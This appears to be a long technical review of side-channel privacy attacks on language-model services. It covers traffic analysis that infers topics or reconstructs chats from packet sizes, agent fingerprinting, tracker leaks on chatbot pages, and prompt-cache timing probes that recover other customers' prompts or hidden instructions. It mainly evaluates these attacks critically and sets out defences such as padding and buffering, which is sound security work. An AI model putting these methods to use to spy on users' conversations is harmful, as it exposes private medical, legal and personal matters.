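Suppose a law firm uses a model to summarise 400 case documents a day. Each document is about 12,000 bytes, or 3,000 tokens, and each summary is 250 tokens. If the firm's software sends each document as soon as somebody files it, an observer on the upstream link sees 400 exchanges and can tell the size of each document and the minute it arrived. An unusually long document filed just after a court hearing would be easy to pick out.

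Instead, the software can upload all 400 at 22:00 as one job of 4.8 MB, far below every provider's limit, and fetch the summaries at 06:00. If the job isn't ready, the software waits for the next fixed time. Documents that arrive evenly between 09:00 and 17:00 then wait 17 hours on average. At Anthropic's batch prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the job costs

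1.2 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.70,

compared with $3.40 for separate calls, not counting any tokens that the model spends on reasoning.

The size of the upload still shows roughly how many documents there were. Padding with Padmé would enlarge it by only 1%, to 4.85 MB, but at this size Padmé rounds up to multiples of 131,072 bytes, which is only about 11 documents. Padding to the next power of two would add 75% and make all batches of about 350 to 700 documents the same size. Neither method hides the number once the results are downloaded, because the firm can't pad the download. If each summary with its wrapping takes about 1,500 bytes, 600,000 bytes of results indicate about 400 documents.

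To hide how many documents it processes, the firm would have to submit the same number every night, say 500, using dummy documents of ordinary length to make up the difference. This raises the cost to about $2.13, still well below the price of separate calls. Few firms would need to do this, since the number of documents per day is rarely a secret and the batch already hides the individual documents.

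### Rewording, temperature and splitting

Some easier measures give little protection, even though they look helpful in experiments. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the model from traffic at one fixed temperature setting. Changing the temperature lowered its accuracy from 93.2% to 75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5, with no steady trend. An observer who expects different settings can include them in the training data, and can do the same with the extra instructions that the researchers wrapped around prompts.

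Both tests concerned which model was answering. McDonald and Bar Or instead identified the topic, and could do so despite new wordings and a high temperature. Raising the temperature also did little to hide a classifier's label. When Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie raised it from 0 to 0.7, the attack's success rate fell from 82.9% to 80.8% on one model and rose from 86.9% to 87.8% on another.

Splitting a conversation into several short ones keeps requests small because each has less history to resend. But it also gives an observer several traces on the same subject, and having more traces helped the attacker in the translation test and in Carlini and Nasr's timing attack. Sending the parts to different providers helps against an observer near one provider's servers, but not against one on the user's own connection, which carries all the parts.

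## Applications that pass a model's answers on to their users

A provider's padding protects an answer only until it reaches the server that requested it. The legal-advice website's server decrypts each message from the provider, keeps the new piece of text and discards the rest, including the random characters. It then sends the text to the user's browser in a new message. Unless the website's developers add their own padding, the size of this second message reveals the text's length. OpenAI's API reference makes this limit clear by mentioning only the links between "your application and the OpenAI API".

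The unprotected link is also more sensitive, because it ends at a user's own router, while the upstream link mixes the answers for all the website's users.

### Seven types of deployment

In *NetEcho*, Zhang and colleagues divided language-model applications into seven common types, according to who runs the model and how the text reaches the user.

| Type | Examples | Defence they found |
|---|---|---|
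| Vendor's chat page, open model | DeepSeek, SiliconFlow | None |
| API, open model | DeepSeek, SiliconFlow | One to three tokens per packet |
| Vendor's chat page, proprietary model | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Token batching and padding |
| API, proprietary model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | About two tokens per packet |
| Independent chatbot on a proprietary model's API | Glass Health, Harvey | Token batching, upstream only |
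| Independent chatbot behind a padded API or proxy | Applications on Cloudflare, LMArena | Padding, upstream only |
| API of self-hosted serving software | FastChat | Varying numbers of tokens per packet, from speculative decoding |

Zhang and colleagues tested a GPT-based chatbot that used Next.js, a popular web framework, as an example of an application that passes a model's answers on to its users. They did not attack Glass Health or Harvey.

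OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could fully defend their own chat pages because each company writes both the server software and the page that receives the server's messages, so it can change the message format at both ends.

### Topics

Zhang and colleagues tested the other six types on medical and legal conversations. The medical prompts, taken from a collection of synthetic patient records, each listed a patient's symptoms and asked which disease on a given list fitted best. The legal prompts used clauses from contracts in US securities filings. Each dataset had ten topics, so guessing would score about 10%.

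| System | Tokens per packet | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat page | One | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | One to three | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o API | Nearly always two | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT | One | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on vLLM | One | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| vLLM API | Varies | 87.4% | 85.6% |

The GPT-4o API sent tokens in pairs, which the chatbot split so that it could forward each token separately. This reduced the classifier's error rate on medical topics from 27% to 8%. Each test set had roughly 500 traces, so a 19-point drop is too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also added padding to the vLLM server behind the other chatbot, but the classifier still recognised about nine topics in ten on the downstream link.

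Ten topics make an easy test, so a second version of the legal test used 100 topics, some far more common than others, and 80,000 samples. Accuracy was still 92% on the chatbot and 80% on the API.

### Text

Zhang and colleagues then tried to reconstruct whole conversations. They searched their own conversations with the application for those whose traces most resembled the victim's. Using these as examples, a language model on their own computers wrote an answer that fitted the observed lengths. A second model produced a guess at the question, which they sent to the application. They compared the new trace with the victim's and repeated the process up to three times.

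By their standard, an average similarity of at least 50% over question and answer, about 95% of 1,200 attempts succeeded.

The 50% standard is too low to show that the attack recovered much text. In the medical dataset, the conversations that the attacker looked up in the first step already had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the victim's question and 0.86 to the answer. An attacker could pass it by presenting one of their own conversations as the recovered text. The table shows averages across the six systems for the paper's three measures of similarity, which compare letters, words and meaning.

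| | Attacker's own most similar conversations | After reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 80% | 83% |
| Medical answers | 57% | 66% |
| Legal questions | 42% | 53% |
| Legal answers | 63% | 83% |

Zhang and colleagues report recovering 80% of the medical questions, but nearly all of the similarity between the recovered and original questions comes from the template the questions share.

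The attack did much better on the chatbot's answers than on the GPT-4o API's. On a letter-by-letter similarity scale where 1 means identical, the attacker's own conversations scored 0.32 against the medical answers and 0.42 against the legal ones. Reconstruction raised these scores to 0.47 and 0.49 on the API, and to 0.85 and 0.86 on the chatbot. The application forwarded tokens one at a time, which exposed wording that the API had mostly hidden by sending tokens in pairs.

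The attack is affordable. Zhang and colleagues spent about $55 on API calls and used their own graphics processors for 150 hours, or seven and a half minutes per conversation. They needed another 80 hours to generate training data with a local model. The test with 100 topics cost $1,000 in API calls.

### Assumptions and dates

The attacker has to ask the same application thousands of questions, and the website's operator pays for the answers. With a limit of 50 questions a day per account, asking 5,000 questions would take 100 days with one account but only ten days with ten. Such limits slow an attacker down and make the collection easier to notice, but they don't prevent it.

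The structure of the prompts is a bigger reason for doubt. In the medical test, every question had the same form, and the "topic" was the disease that the model had to pick from a list. Questions to the legal-advice site follow no such template, and one answer may cover custody, housing and police protection. Zhang and colleagues found that recovery was worse on the 5% of samples that least resembled their training data, but still about 50% or more on average. But those samples came from the same datasets and had the same format, so they don't show how well the attack would work on free-form questions. Every test conversation also belonged to one of the known topics, so the accuracy figures don't account for false alarms from conversations about other subjects.

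Zhang and colleagues' description of the APIs was out of date when their paper appeared. They wrote that "API paths remain unpadded" and named Cloudflare as the only exception they knew of, but they submitted the paper on 29 October 2025, after OpenAI's August fix. For that fix, McDonald and Bar Or cite the update to OpenAI's Python library that added GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the API on 7 August, according to its *Changelog*.

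Zhang and colleagues give no dates for their traces. In the GPT-4o API test, they guessed questions with o4-mini, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025, so this part of the work took place between then and late October. They appear to have recorded the GPT-4o API traffic before August, or with the padding off, because they measured accuracies of 73% and 81%, while their analysis implies that padding would reduce accuracy on that API to about 10%. This evidence is not conclusive, because they rebuilt some trace information from the text the APIs returned, which contains no padding.

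Whichever date is right, the GPT-4o API figures don't apply to the service with padding switched on. The chatbot figures are still relevant because OpenAI's padding would not have reached the browser.

### Buffering and padding on the application's server

The compatibility problems that discourage providers from padding their APIs hardly arise on the downstream link. The legal-advice site's developers write both the server code and the page, so they can use any format. Their server can buffer the incoming text and apply the combination of token batching, padding and dummy packets described earlier, and the page can discard the filler. To hide the exact duration, the server can keep sending filler after the answer ends, until the next of a few fixed stopping times.

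The server has to measure each message in bytes after encoding it, because counting characters would produce messages of slightly different sizes.

An application can display text smoothly even when it arrives in bursts. A developer writing for the database company Upstash recommends separating the network stream from the display. The page stores each chunk as it arrives and shows the text letter by letter at a steady speed. The developer wanted smoother text, but the same code would also hide the half-second steps of a padded stream from users.

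The table compares several designs for a 250-token answer from a model that produces 50 tokens a second. At McDonald and Bar Or's average of 4.52 characters per token, the answer has about 1,130 characters, so it fits in 2,048 bytes.

| What the server sends | Wait for the first text | What an observer can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Each token as it arrives | Almost none | The length and timing of every token |
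| Paragraphs of about 60 tokens, without padding | 1.2 seconds | The number, length and timing of the paragraphs |
| 1,024 bytes every half second, with no filler after the last text | 0.5 seconds | The start and, to the nearest half second, the duration |
| The whole answer in 2,048 bytes | 5 seconds | How long the model took, and so roughly how much it wrote |
| The whole answer in 2,048 bytes, always 10 seconds after the question | 10 seconds | That somebody asked a question and the answer was not unusually long |

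Sending whole paragraphs is the easiest change, but McDonald and Bar Or's results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sends similarly large batches, suggest that it offers weak protection without padding. For a conversation, sending 1,024 bytes every half second is probably the best compromise. The last design suits a form that a user fills in once, if they can wait for the answer. In every case, the page should also pad the user's question to one of a few sizes before sending it.

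### What frameworks and gateways offer

Zhang and colleagues found that Next.js and FastChat, a framework for language-model applications, did not support such padding. Other tools offer buffering, but mainly to make text appear more smoothly.

AI SDK's *smoothStream* describes a function that collects text on the server and releases it in complete words, with a default delay of 10 milliseconds. Since most English tokens are whole words, an observer would learn nearly as much from the word lengths as from the token lengths. A model generating 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, which is longer than the delay, so much of its timing would also remain visible. A developer can choose to release text by line instead, which in ordinary prose means a whole paragraph at a time. This setting gives the second design in the table, but the developer would still have to add padding.

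Mastra's *smoothStream()* describes a similar function, still experimental, in a framework for building agents. When the function receives anything other than text, it releases the text it has collected and then passes the non-text item on unchanged, so an agent's tool calls would keep their own sizes and timing.

The setting in LangChain's *ChatCompletionStreamOptions* only turns OpenAI's padding on or off, so it affects the upstream link.

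Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which forwards requests to many providers, has padded all streamed answers since 2024, which helps when the provider adds no padding itself. But the gateway normally sits between the provider and the application's server, so its padding reaches the browser only if the server forwards each message whole. Developers who want padding between their server and the browser will probably need to write it themselves and check that later updates don't remove it.

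### Requests that accompany the answer

A chat page also sends and receives other data, any of which can reveal what a padded answer hides. If the page saves a draft after every letter, it has the same flaw as the search sites whose autocomplete let researchers reconstruct whole queries. If the model writes a title for each conversation, the title may arrive in a separate small message whose length depends on the subject. If the legal-advice site shows a helpline banner only next to answers about abuse, the browser's request for the banner's picture reveals which conversations are about abuse.

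The developers can save drafts at fixed intervals in messages of fixed size, and send titles and suggested questions inside the padded stream. They can load the banner's picture on every visit, even when the page doesn't display it. A request that depends on the subject reveals more when it goes to another company, because an observer can also see a new server address.

The other company may learn even more. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) asked 20 chatbots for a "pregnancy test near me". One, Genspark, displayed a Google map and put the whole question in the map's URL, so Google received it word for word. Jazlan and colleagues suggest that the application find the place on its own server and send the map service only the coordinates.

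### Scripts that read the conversation

Padding also doesn't protect against a script that reads the page after the browser has decrypted it. Many websites include scripts from other companies to count visitors, measure advertising or record how people use a page. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot platforms between 6 and 20 May 2026, of which 25 were general-purpose and 17 specialised in health, law or education. Trackers received conversation titles on 21 platforms and the user's exact prompt on nine. Both counts include the education service iAsk twice, because the study treats its companion mode for emotional support as a separate platform.

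Most of these leaks come from a design that is harmless elsewhere. An analytics script normally reports the title of the page, which on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot gives each conversation its own page and uses a summary of the user's question as the title, so the script reports that summary.

Bekos and colleagues used a modified browser to find which actions triggered the leaks on nine general-purpose platforms. Six leaked a title or prompt when the user submitted a question, and all nine leaked the title when the user went back to an earlier conversation. A developer who tests a page by asking one question would therefore have missed the leak on three platforms.

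You.com put the prompt into the page's URL, which advertising scripts read. Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay a visitor's session, collected text from all over the page and could take the prompt from the input box.

Of the 21 platforms, 19 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, sometimes in hashed form, and on 15 of them the same company received both the address and the conversation data. Two of the four legal services leaked titles, and one of them, AI Lawyer, sent the title and the email address in the same request to Meta and ByteDance. These companies get an exact summary and a means of identifying the person, whereas a network observer gets only a probable topic.

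The audit may understate how many prompts leak. A few weeks earlier, Jazlan and colleagues had found Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sending Clarity the exact question and parts of the answer, but none of them is among the nine platforms. The three services may have changed between the two studies, or the later audit may have missed compressed data, which Jazlan and colleagues unpacked before searching. The audit may also overstate the problem for some users, because Bekos and colleagues accepted all tracking requests and measured only from the eastern United States. Visitors who refuse consent or live under stricter laws may encounter fewer trackers.

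These leaks are easier to fix than leaks through packet sizes. ChatGPT and Grok removed those trackers during the study, and the legal service TheLawGPT corrected its settings after Bekos and colleagues notified it. Seven of the chatbots had a private mode, in which Jazlan and colleagues found no content or identity going to third parties.

The legal-advice site should keep outside scripts off every page that displays a conversation, give all those pages the same title, and leave the user's words out of their addresses. It can enforce the first rule by sending the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the servers a page may load scripts from and send data to. The developers still have to check what their own server passes on. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, sent its Clarity data through a Copilot address, though Jazlan and colleagues saw no readable conversation text in it.

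## Agents and their pattern of calls

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task, calls a tool such as a web search, receives the result and decides what to do next, until it has an answer. In each round, an observer sees a request, a reply and a pause while the tool runs. The observer may also see a connection to another server, usually along with that server's name.

Suppose somebody runs an agent on a laptop to find out how to get a protection order. The laptop contacts the model provider, then a family court, then the provider again, then a women's shelter. An observer who sees only those names can infer the subject.

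The requests also grow, as in a chat that resends the whole conversation, but here the increase includes the tool's result. If two successive requests are 21,000 and 49,500 bytes long and the reply between them is 500 bytes, the tool returned about 28,000 bytes. That could be enough to tell a long court judgment from a short form.

How much someone watching the user's network connection can learn depends on where each of the agent's tools runs. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recorded agent traffic, gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code runs web searches on the provider's servers, so a search looks like more traffic with the provider. But when it fetches a particular page, the user's own computer looks up the site's address and downloads the page.

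### Recognising the task of a team

The benchmark that Pouryousef and colleagues published in September 2026 also covers teams of two to five agents. The teams worked on ten types of task, including bargaining, database repair, report writing and debating. Each type had 15 tasks, and the teams repeated each task up to 15 times. In the "graph" arrangement, every agent could talk to every other, while in the "star" arrangement, a central planner handed out the work and combined the results. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents.

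| What the classifier used | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All 247 traffic statistics | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| No statistics based on size | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Traffic of one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic of up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The second row shows that the order and timing of the steps reveal the type of task even without sizes, so padding alone would probably not hide it. The third row matters if the agents run on different machines and an observer can record only one of them.

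Requests leaked more information than the researchers' summary suggests. The researchers attribute the leak partly to how the model's responses are split into packets, but seven of the ten most useful statistics for the graph arrangement, and five of ten for the star, describe traffic from the agents to the model. Providers' padding fields don't affect that traffic. Some of this signal may come from the benchmark, which takes several task types from separate datasets with their own formats. The classifier was tested on new tasks, but its training data included others from the same datasets.

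The accuracy of a classifier trained on one arrangement fell from 83% to 52% on the other. An observer therefore needs either to know roughly how the target's agents cooperate or to collect traces of several arrangements.

All the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the researchers' own server. This isolates the effect of the task but leaves open how well the attack would work on commercial models. Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the traffic at a local proxy, on a connection that never left the computer, so no network congestion disturbed the timing. Such connections usually allow far larger packets than the roughly 1,500 bytes common on the internet, so the size of one packet can reveal the length of a whole request. As in the tests on single conversations, every trace belonged to a known category and was already cut to length.

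The abstract reports 2,838 team runs and an accuracy of up to 90.7%. The body reports 4,070 successful runs, 3,970 of them with usable recordings, and a best accuracy of 86.0% with all statistics. The paper does not explain either difference. As with the results for kinds of prompt, the body's figures are safer to use.

### Recognising the agent and its user

Moving the loop to a server does not automatically hide it. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes AgentPrint, an attack on 50 popular GPTs, the customised assistants that people offer through ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers run the GPTs' tools, so the user's browser mostly exchanges data with OpenAI, but the pattern of work is still visible. An image generator sends some text, pauses and then delivers a large burst of data, while a diagram tool sends a description, makes one slow call to another company and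 goes idle.

The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each GPT to trigger its special functions, and recorded an automated browser's traffic. They divided each trace into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each direction, and trained a neural network on the counts. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, averaged over the 50 GPTs.

| Traffic the observer sees | Only the 50 GPTs | With other GPTs mixed in |
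|---|---|---|
| Connection to OpenAI only | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All the browser's connections | 0.866 | 0.848 |

Hiding every connection except the one to OpenAI would therefore have lowered the score by only about 0.04. The researchers assume the provider already batches and pads tokens, which hides word lengths but not a 20-second wait for an image.

The test favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers left out GPTs that did nothing special and discarded short text-only answers, so the data contain few of the conversations that would be hardest to tell apart. They also collected only 428 traces from GPTs outside the chosen 50, compared with 7,311 from inside. By their own figures, about a third of conversations with the 500 most popular GPTs were with those outside the top 50.

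AgentPrint's second stage predicts a person's occupation from the agents they use. For simulated users in jobs well suited to language models, the correct occupational group was among the top three predictions 73.9% of the time. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people, but they chose and ranked GPTs in a survey instead of having their traffic recorded. The researchers then added errors to imitate imperfect recognition of the agents.

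The 69.1% accuracy across three guesses is only slightly better than the 67% achieved by always naming managers, technologists and clerical or service workers, who made up 33 of the 49 participants. The first guess was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager", so the choice of agents reveals something about occupation. A survey of 49 people cannot show how much an observer would learn from real traffic.

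### Agents on the user's own device

For *ANT*, Li and colleagues recorded 3,114 runs of three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) on 20 tasks. They grouped the tasks into five scenarios: engineering with code and data, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications, and cybersecurity misuse. To test whether a classifier recognises single actions, they used the agents' logs to divide the traffic into about 40,000 steps, such as "search" or "code creation".

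Researchers hid the network addresses and tried 13 existing classifiers. The best one named the right scenario in 72.7% of runs, while always guessing the most common scenario, general questions, would have been right about 33% of the time. Single steps were harder to identify. Eight classifiers had to choose among 47 kinds of step and were right 35.5% to 46.2% of the time, while always guessing "search" would have been right 25% of the time.

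Most of the information the classifiers could use came from the connection to the model. When Li and colleagues retrained eight of the classifiers on the model traffic alone, average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points, and when they removed the model traffic, it fell by 4.3. An observer could therefore still infer the scenario fairly well if only the tools' connections were hidden.

Server names reveal much more about the subject. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that run on the user's computer and search the web to gather material for a report. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 domains for one question. The researchers gave a language model five lists of domains, each with the prompt behind it, then asked it to reconstruct the prompt behind a new list. A second model graded each reconstruction from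 0 to 1.

| What the observer sees | Same purpose | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| All domains, plus those of one decoy question | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| All domains, plus those of five decoy questions | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| A tenth of the domains | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| One domain in fifty | 0.35 | 0.28 |

These scores are grades rather than shares of prompts recovered, and each is an average over only 20 test prompts. Even a list of one or two domains scored 0.35 for purpose, so guesses that would fit many questions probably earn some credit. Adding visit times did not consistently help the attack.

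The decoys were questions on related subjects that the agent researched at the same time as the real one. Visiting seven sites instead of 70 protected the prompt about as well as adding one decoy. It also reduced the agent's work, whereas a decoy roughly doubles it. The quality score of the finished reports hardly changed, at 8.54 compared with 8.55, though a language model gave that score too.

### Designing the loop

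| Measure | What it hides on the user's link | Cost | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the loop on a server and send one shaped answer | Tool connections, growing requests, pauses | Hosting; the operator sees the files and results | None with shaping; without it, AgentPrint still scored 0.824 |
| Send all tool calls through one gateway | The names of the tools' servers | An extra hop; one more party that sees the destinations; one point of failure | None |
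| Use fewer or more general sites | Telling server names | Specialised sources may be missing | Purpose score down from 0.77 to 0.61 with a tenth of the domains |
| Fetch common material in advance | The connection between a question and a download | Outdated copies, unnecessary downloads | None |
| Run steps on a fixed schedule | The number and timing of steps | Long waits, and dummy calls to fill empty slots | None for agents |

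For the legal-advice service, running the agent loop on the website's server is the best starting point. The user's router then records a connection to the site, not to a court or a shelter. Progress messages such as "checking the court's fees" belong inside the padded stream, as do titles and suggested questions.

Suppose the agent needs three to eight steps of about five seconds each, averaging 25 seconds per run. The server could send 1,024 bytes every half second and always end the stream after 80 seconds. This takes 160 packets, or about 164,000 bytes, which is smaller than a single picture on many web pages. As long as no run exceeds 80 seconds, an observer would learn when the question arrived but not how many steps it took. The user can still see the text as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the stream to end.

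The upstream link still carries every call in the loop, although mixed with calls from other users' runs. To hide the steps there too, the server would have to make eight calls for every question, ten seconds apart, and pad each request to a common size. The average wait would rise from 25 seconds to as much as 80, and the service would pay for 60% more model calls. Few services would accept this for live answers, though it could be acceptable for a nightly job.

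Some agents must run on the user's device, for example because they edit local files. They can send their tool calls through a gateway, but it has to be beyond the link that the observer records, because a gateway on the same laptop would still contact the court from the user's home. A developer can also choose tools that run on the provider's servers, as Claude Code's web search does. The provider then learns what the agent looks for, although it would usually see that in the next prompt anyway.

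Fetching in advance suits material that many users need. The legal-advice site could download statutes, forms and lists of courts every night, whether or not anybody has asked about them. It would still need live requests for facts that change during the day, and it should send those from the server.

### When an employer has reason to look

Companies have good reasons to want to recognise agents on their networks. An agent can run commands and read files with all the rights of the employee who started it, and a company that doesn't know about the agent cannot check where the data goes. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's rules and 61% avoided revealing their use. They also note that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

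Many companies detect the use of AI services by comparing the server names in their network logs with a catalogue. As Canale and Soulis point out, this method does not show which program opened a connection, so an approved application and an employee's own script look the same if they call the same provider. The method also misses laptops outside the company network and models that run locally.

Their alternative runs on the employee's Windows computer. Once an hour, it checks which programs are connected to known model services and whether those programs have also started a command line. It does not read prompts or files, and it informs the user instead of blocking the agent. In a test with 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, it detected each agent in most runs. Two simpler rules that used only behaviour also flagged every harmless program that acted like an agent but connected to an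 ordinary service. The detector found an intermittently active agent in only about one scan in three.

Li and colleagues built *ANT* for this kind of oversight and acknowledge that attackers could use the same methods to spy on people. Traffic analysis is so far poor at catching misuse. All 13 classifiers were right in more than 90% of the 209 test runs, but a program that never flagged anything would have been too, because 189 of the runs were harmless. Seven classifiers missed more than half of the malicious runs. One of the better ones, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two harmless ones. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

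Measures that protect users from outsiders can also hinder an employer's security monitoring. A gateway with a neutral name hides an agent's destinations from both a stranger on the Wi-Fi and the company's security team. Canale and Soulis treat a setting that redirects model calls to an unknown server as a possible sign of an unapproved relay, so their detector might report a gateway that someone installed only for privacy.

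An employer can avoid much of this conflict by running the gateway itself. Outsiders then see one company address, while the security team can see which programs use which services and withdraw access if necessary. The gateway doesn't need to store prompts for this. The company should tell its staff what it records. Classifying the traces would also show what employees are working on or asking about. Canale and Soulis consider that too close to reading the content for a tool meant only to identify which agents are running.

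## Prompt caches shared between customers

A co-tenant can time only the replies to their own requests. Those times carry information about another customer's requests when the server keeps work it did for that customer and reuses it for the co-tenant.

### How a stored prompt saves time

Before a model can produce the first token of an answer, it has to process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to look up that token when it processes later ones. The server keeps the keys and values in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token of the answer.

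In nearly all chat models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical. With prompt caching, a server keeps them after the first request so that it can skip that part of prefill for the second. A request is a hit if its opening is in the cache and a miss otherwise. The first output token arrives sooner on a hit.

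Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the difference on two unrelated systems.

| Model and system | Shared opening | First token after a miss | First token after a hit | Hit/miss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, vLLM on an NVIDIA A100 | 2,119 tokens | 149.6 ms | 32.8 ms | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, vLLM on an NVIDIA A100 | 1,447 tokens | 104.1 ms | 38.7 ms | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, llama.cpp on an Apple M4 | 781 tokens | 1,861 ms | 173 ms | 0.093 |

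The A100 figures come from the server's own counters, so they exclude network delay. In the first row, the cache hit saves 117 milliseconds, or about 0.055 milliseconds per token. Someone timing a single reply over the internet could not detect one cached token but could easily detect 2,000.

### What a probe can test

A co-tenant can try to find out what others have asked by sending a guess and timing the first token of the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening, but it doesn't show who. The guess has to match exactly from the first token, so a co-tenant can't use this method to check whether any prompt contains the word "divorce".

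Many servers match prompts in blocks. vLLM uses blocks of 16 tokens by default and gives each block an identifier, *h*, computed with a hash function *H* from the block's own tokens and the previous block's identifier:

*h*₀ = *H*(tokens of block 0), *h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, tokens of block *j*)

One wrong token changes the identifier of its block and of every block after it. An attacker with no other information would have to guess 16 tokens at once, and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens gives about 10⁸³ possibilities. SGLang, another widely used serving program, can match token by token, so an attacker can extend a guess one token at a time.

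Prompts built from a known template are much easier to guess. Suppose a clinic's software sends "Write to the insurer about a patient with", then one of 50 diagnoses from a menu, then several pages of fixed rules for the letter. A co-tenant who knows the template can try all 50 diagnoses in 50 guesses. Checking a single suspected diagnosis takes one request, and Addagada points out that this is true for any block size.

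The timing difference between a right guess and a wrong one depends on what follows the diagnosis. If 2,000 tokens of fixed rules follow, a right guess saves about 110 milliseconds more than a wrong one at the A100's speed. If the diagnosis is in the last block, the difference is one block, or 0.9 milliseconds. If the user's own words share a 16-token block with the diagnosis, the co-tenant would have to guess those words too.

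A long common preamble mostly reveals that somebody is using the application. A prompt is riskiest for the user when a short private field comes early and a lot of predictable text follows it.

### The audit of commercial APIs

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times in a row. A second account then sent a prompt that began with the first 95% of those letters, and the researchers timed the response. For comparison, they timed responses to completely new prompts of the same length, which could not be in any cache. They collected 250 response times of each kind.

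If the provider does not cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*hit(*t*) − *F*miss(*t*)]

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of replies that arrived within time *t*. The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large would have a probability below 10⁻⁸ without caching, and they lowered this threshold further when they ran several tests on one service. This makes false alarms very unlikely.

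"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports detecting caching at eight providers. Unrelated accounts shared a cache at seven of them: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this applied only to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

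Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the study appeared. The list of seven providers describes 2024, so it can't be used to tell which providers share caches now.

A provider may be caching prompts even if a test doesn't detect it. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens that came from its cache, but the audit found no difference in timing.

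The audit also doesn't show that outsiders could read prompts. Gu and colleagues tried to extract text token by token and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because sending a guess puts it in the cache, and the next attempt may be a hit for that reason alone.

### Conditions behind the high success rates

The EarlyBird, PromptPeek and InputSnatch attacks from 2024 and 2025 had much more alarming results, but all three depended on conditions that the audit lacked.

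*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack called EarlyBird that recovered the tokens of a chatbot's hidden instructions with 89% accuracy, using about 111 requests per token. The attacker was on the same local network as the SGLang server and had trained a model on hundreds of thousands of similar instructions to suggest the next token. The attack needed an average of 5.6 guesses per token.

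To repeat their measurements, Song and colleagues flushed the cache with unrelated requests, then asked the chatbot something to make it load its instructions again. An attacker can do this as often as necessary with an application's standard instructions, but not with a stranger's private question, because the attacker can't make the stranger send it again.

In the 100 most successful of 200 attempts, the attack recovered fewer than 12 tokens on average, and the longest recovered text had 81 tokens. The 89% is also not the share of a prompt that the attack recovered.

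PromptPeek, an attack that Wu and colleagues presented at a 2025 security conference, tested guesses at another customer's prompt by observing the order in which SGLang served waiting requests. SGLang served the requests with the longest cached opening first, so the order of the replies showed which guess was right. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the attack's success rates as 95% to 99%, at 148 to 306 requests per token. The attack doesn't work on a server that schedules requests differently.

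In *InputSnatch* (2024), Zheng and colleagues attacked prompts with a known template. According to Addagada, they recovered the name of a disease in 62% of cases but a description of symptoms in only 13.5%. Symptoms are harder to guess because people describe them in many different ways, whereas the name of a disease can come from a list.

Model size also matters. *Mirage*, which proposes the defence that delays a whole stream, rebuilt the EarlyBird attack to identify one of 467 possible first tokens. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on a model with 14 billion parameters, 33% on one with 8 billion and 6% on one with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process each token, so a cache hit saves more time.

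### How other traffic blurs the signal

Most of these tests ran on servers with little other traffic. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) repeated the basic measurement on a vLLM server that real people were using and added synthetic requests in the background.

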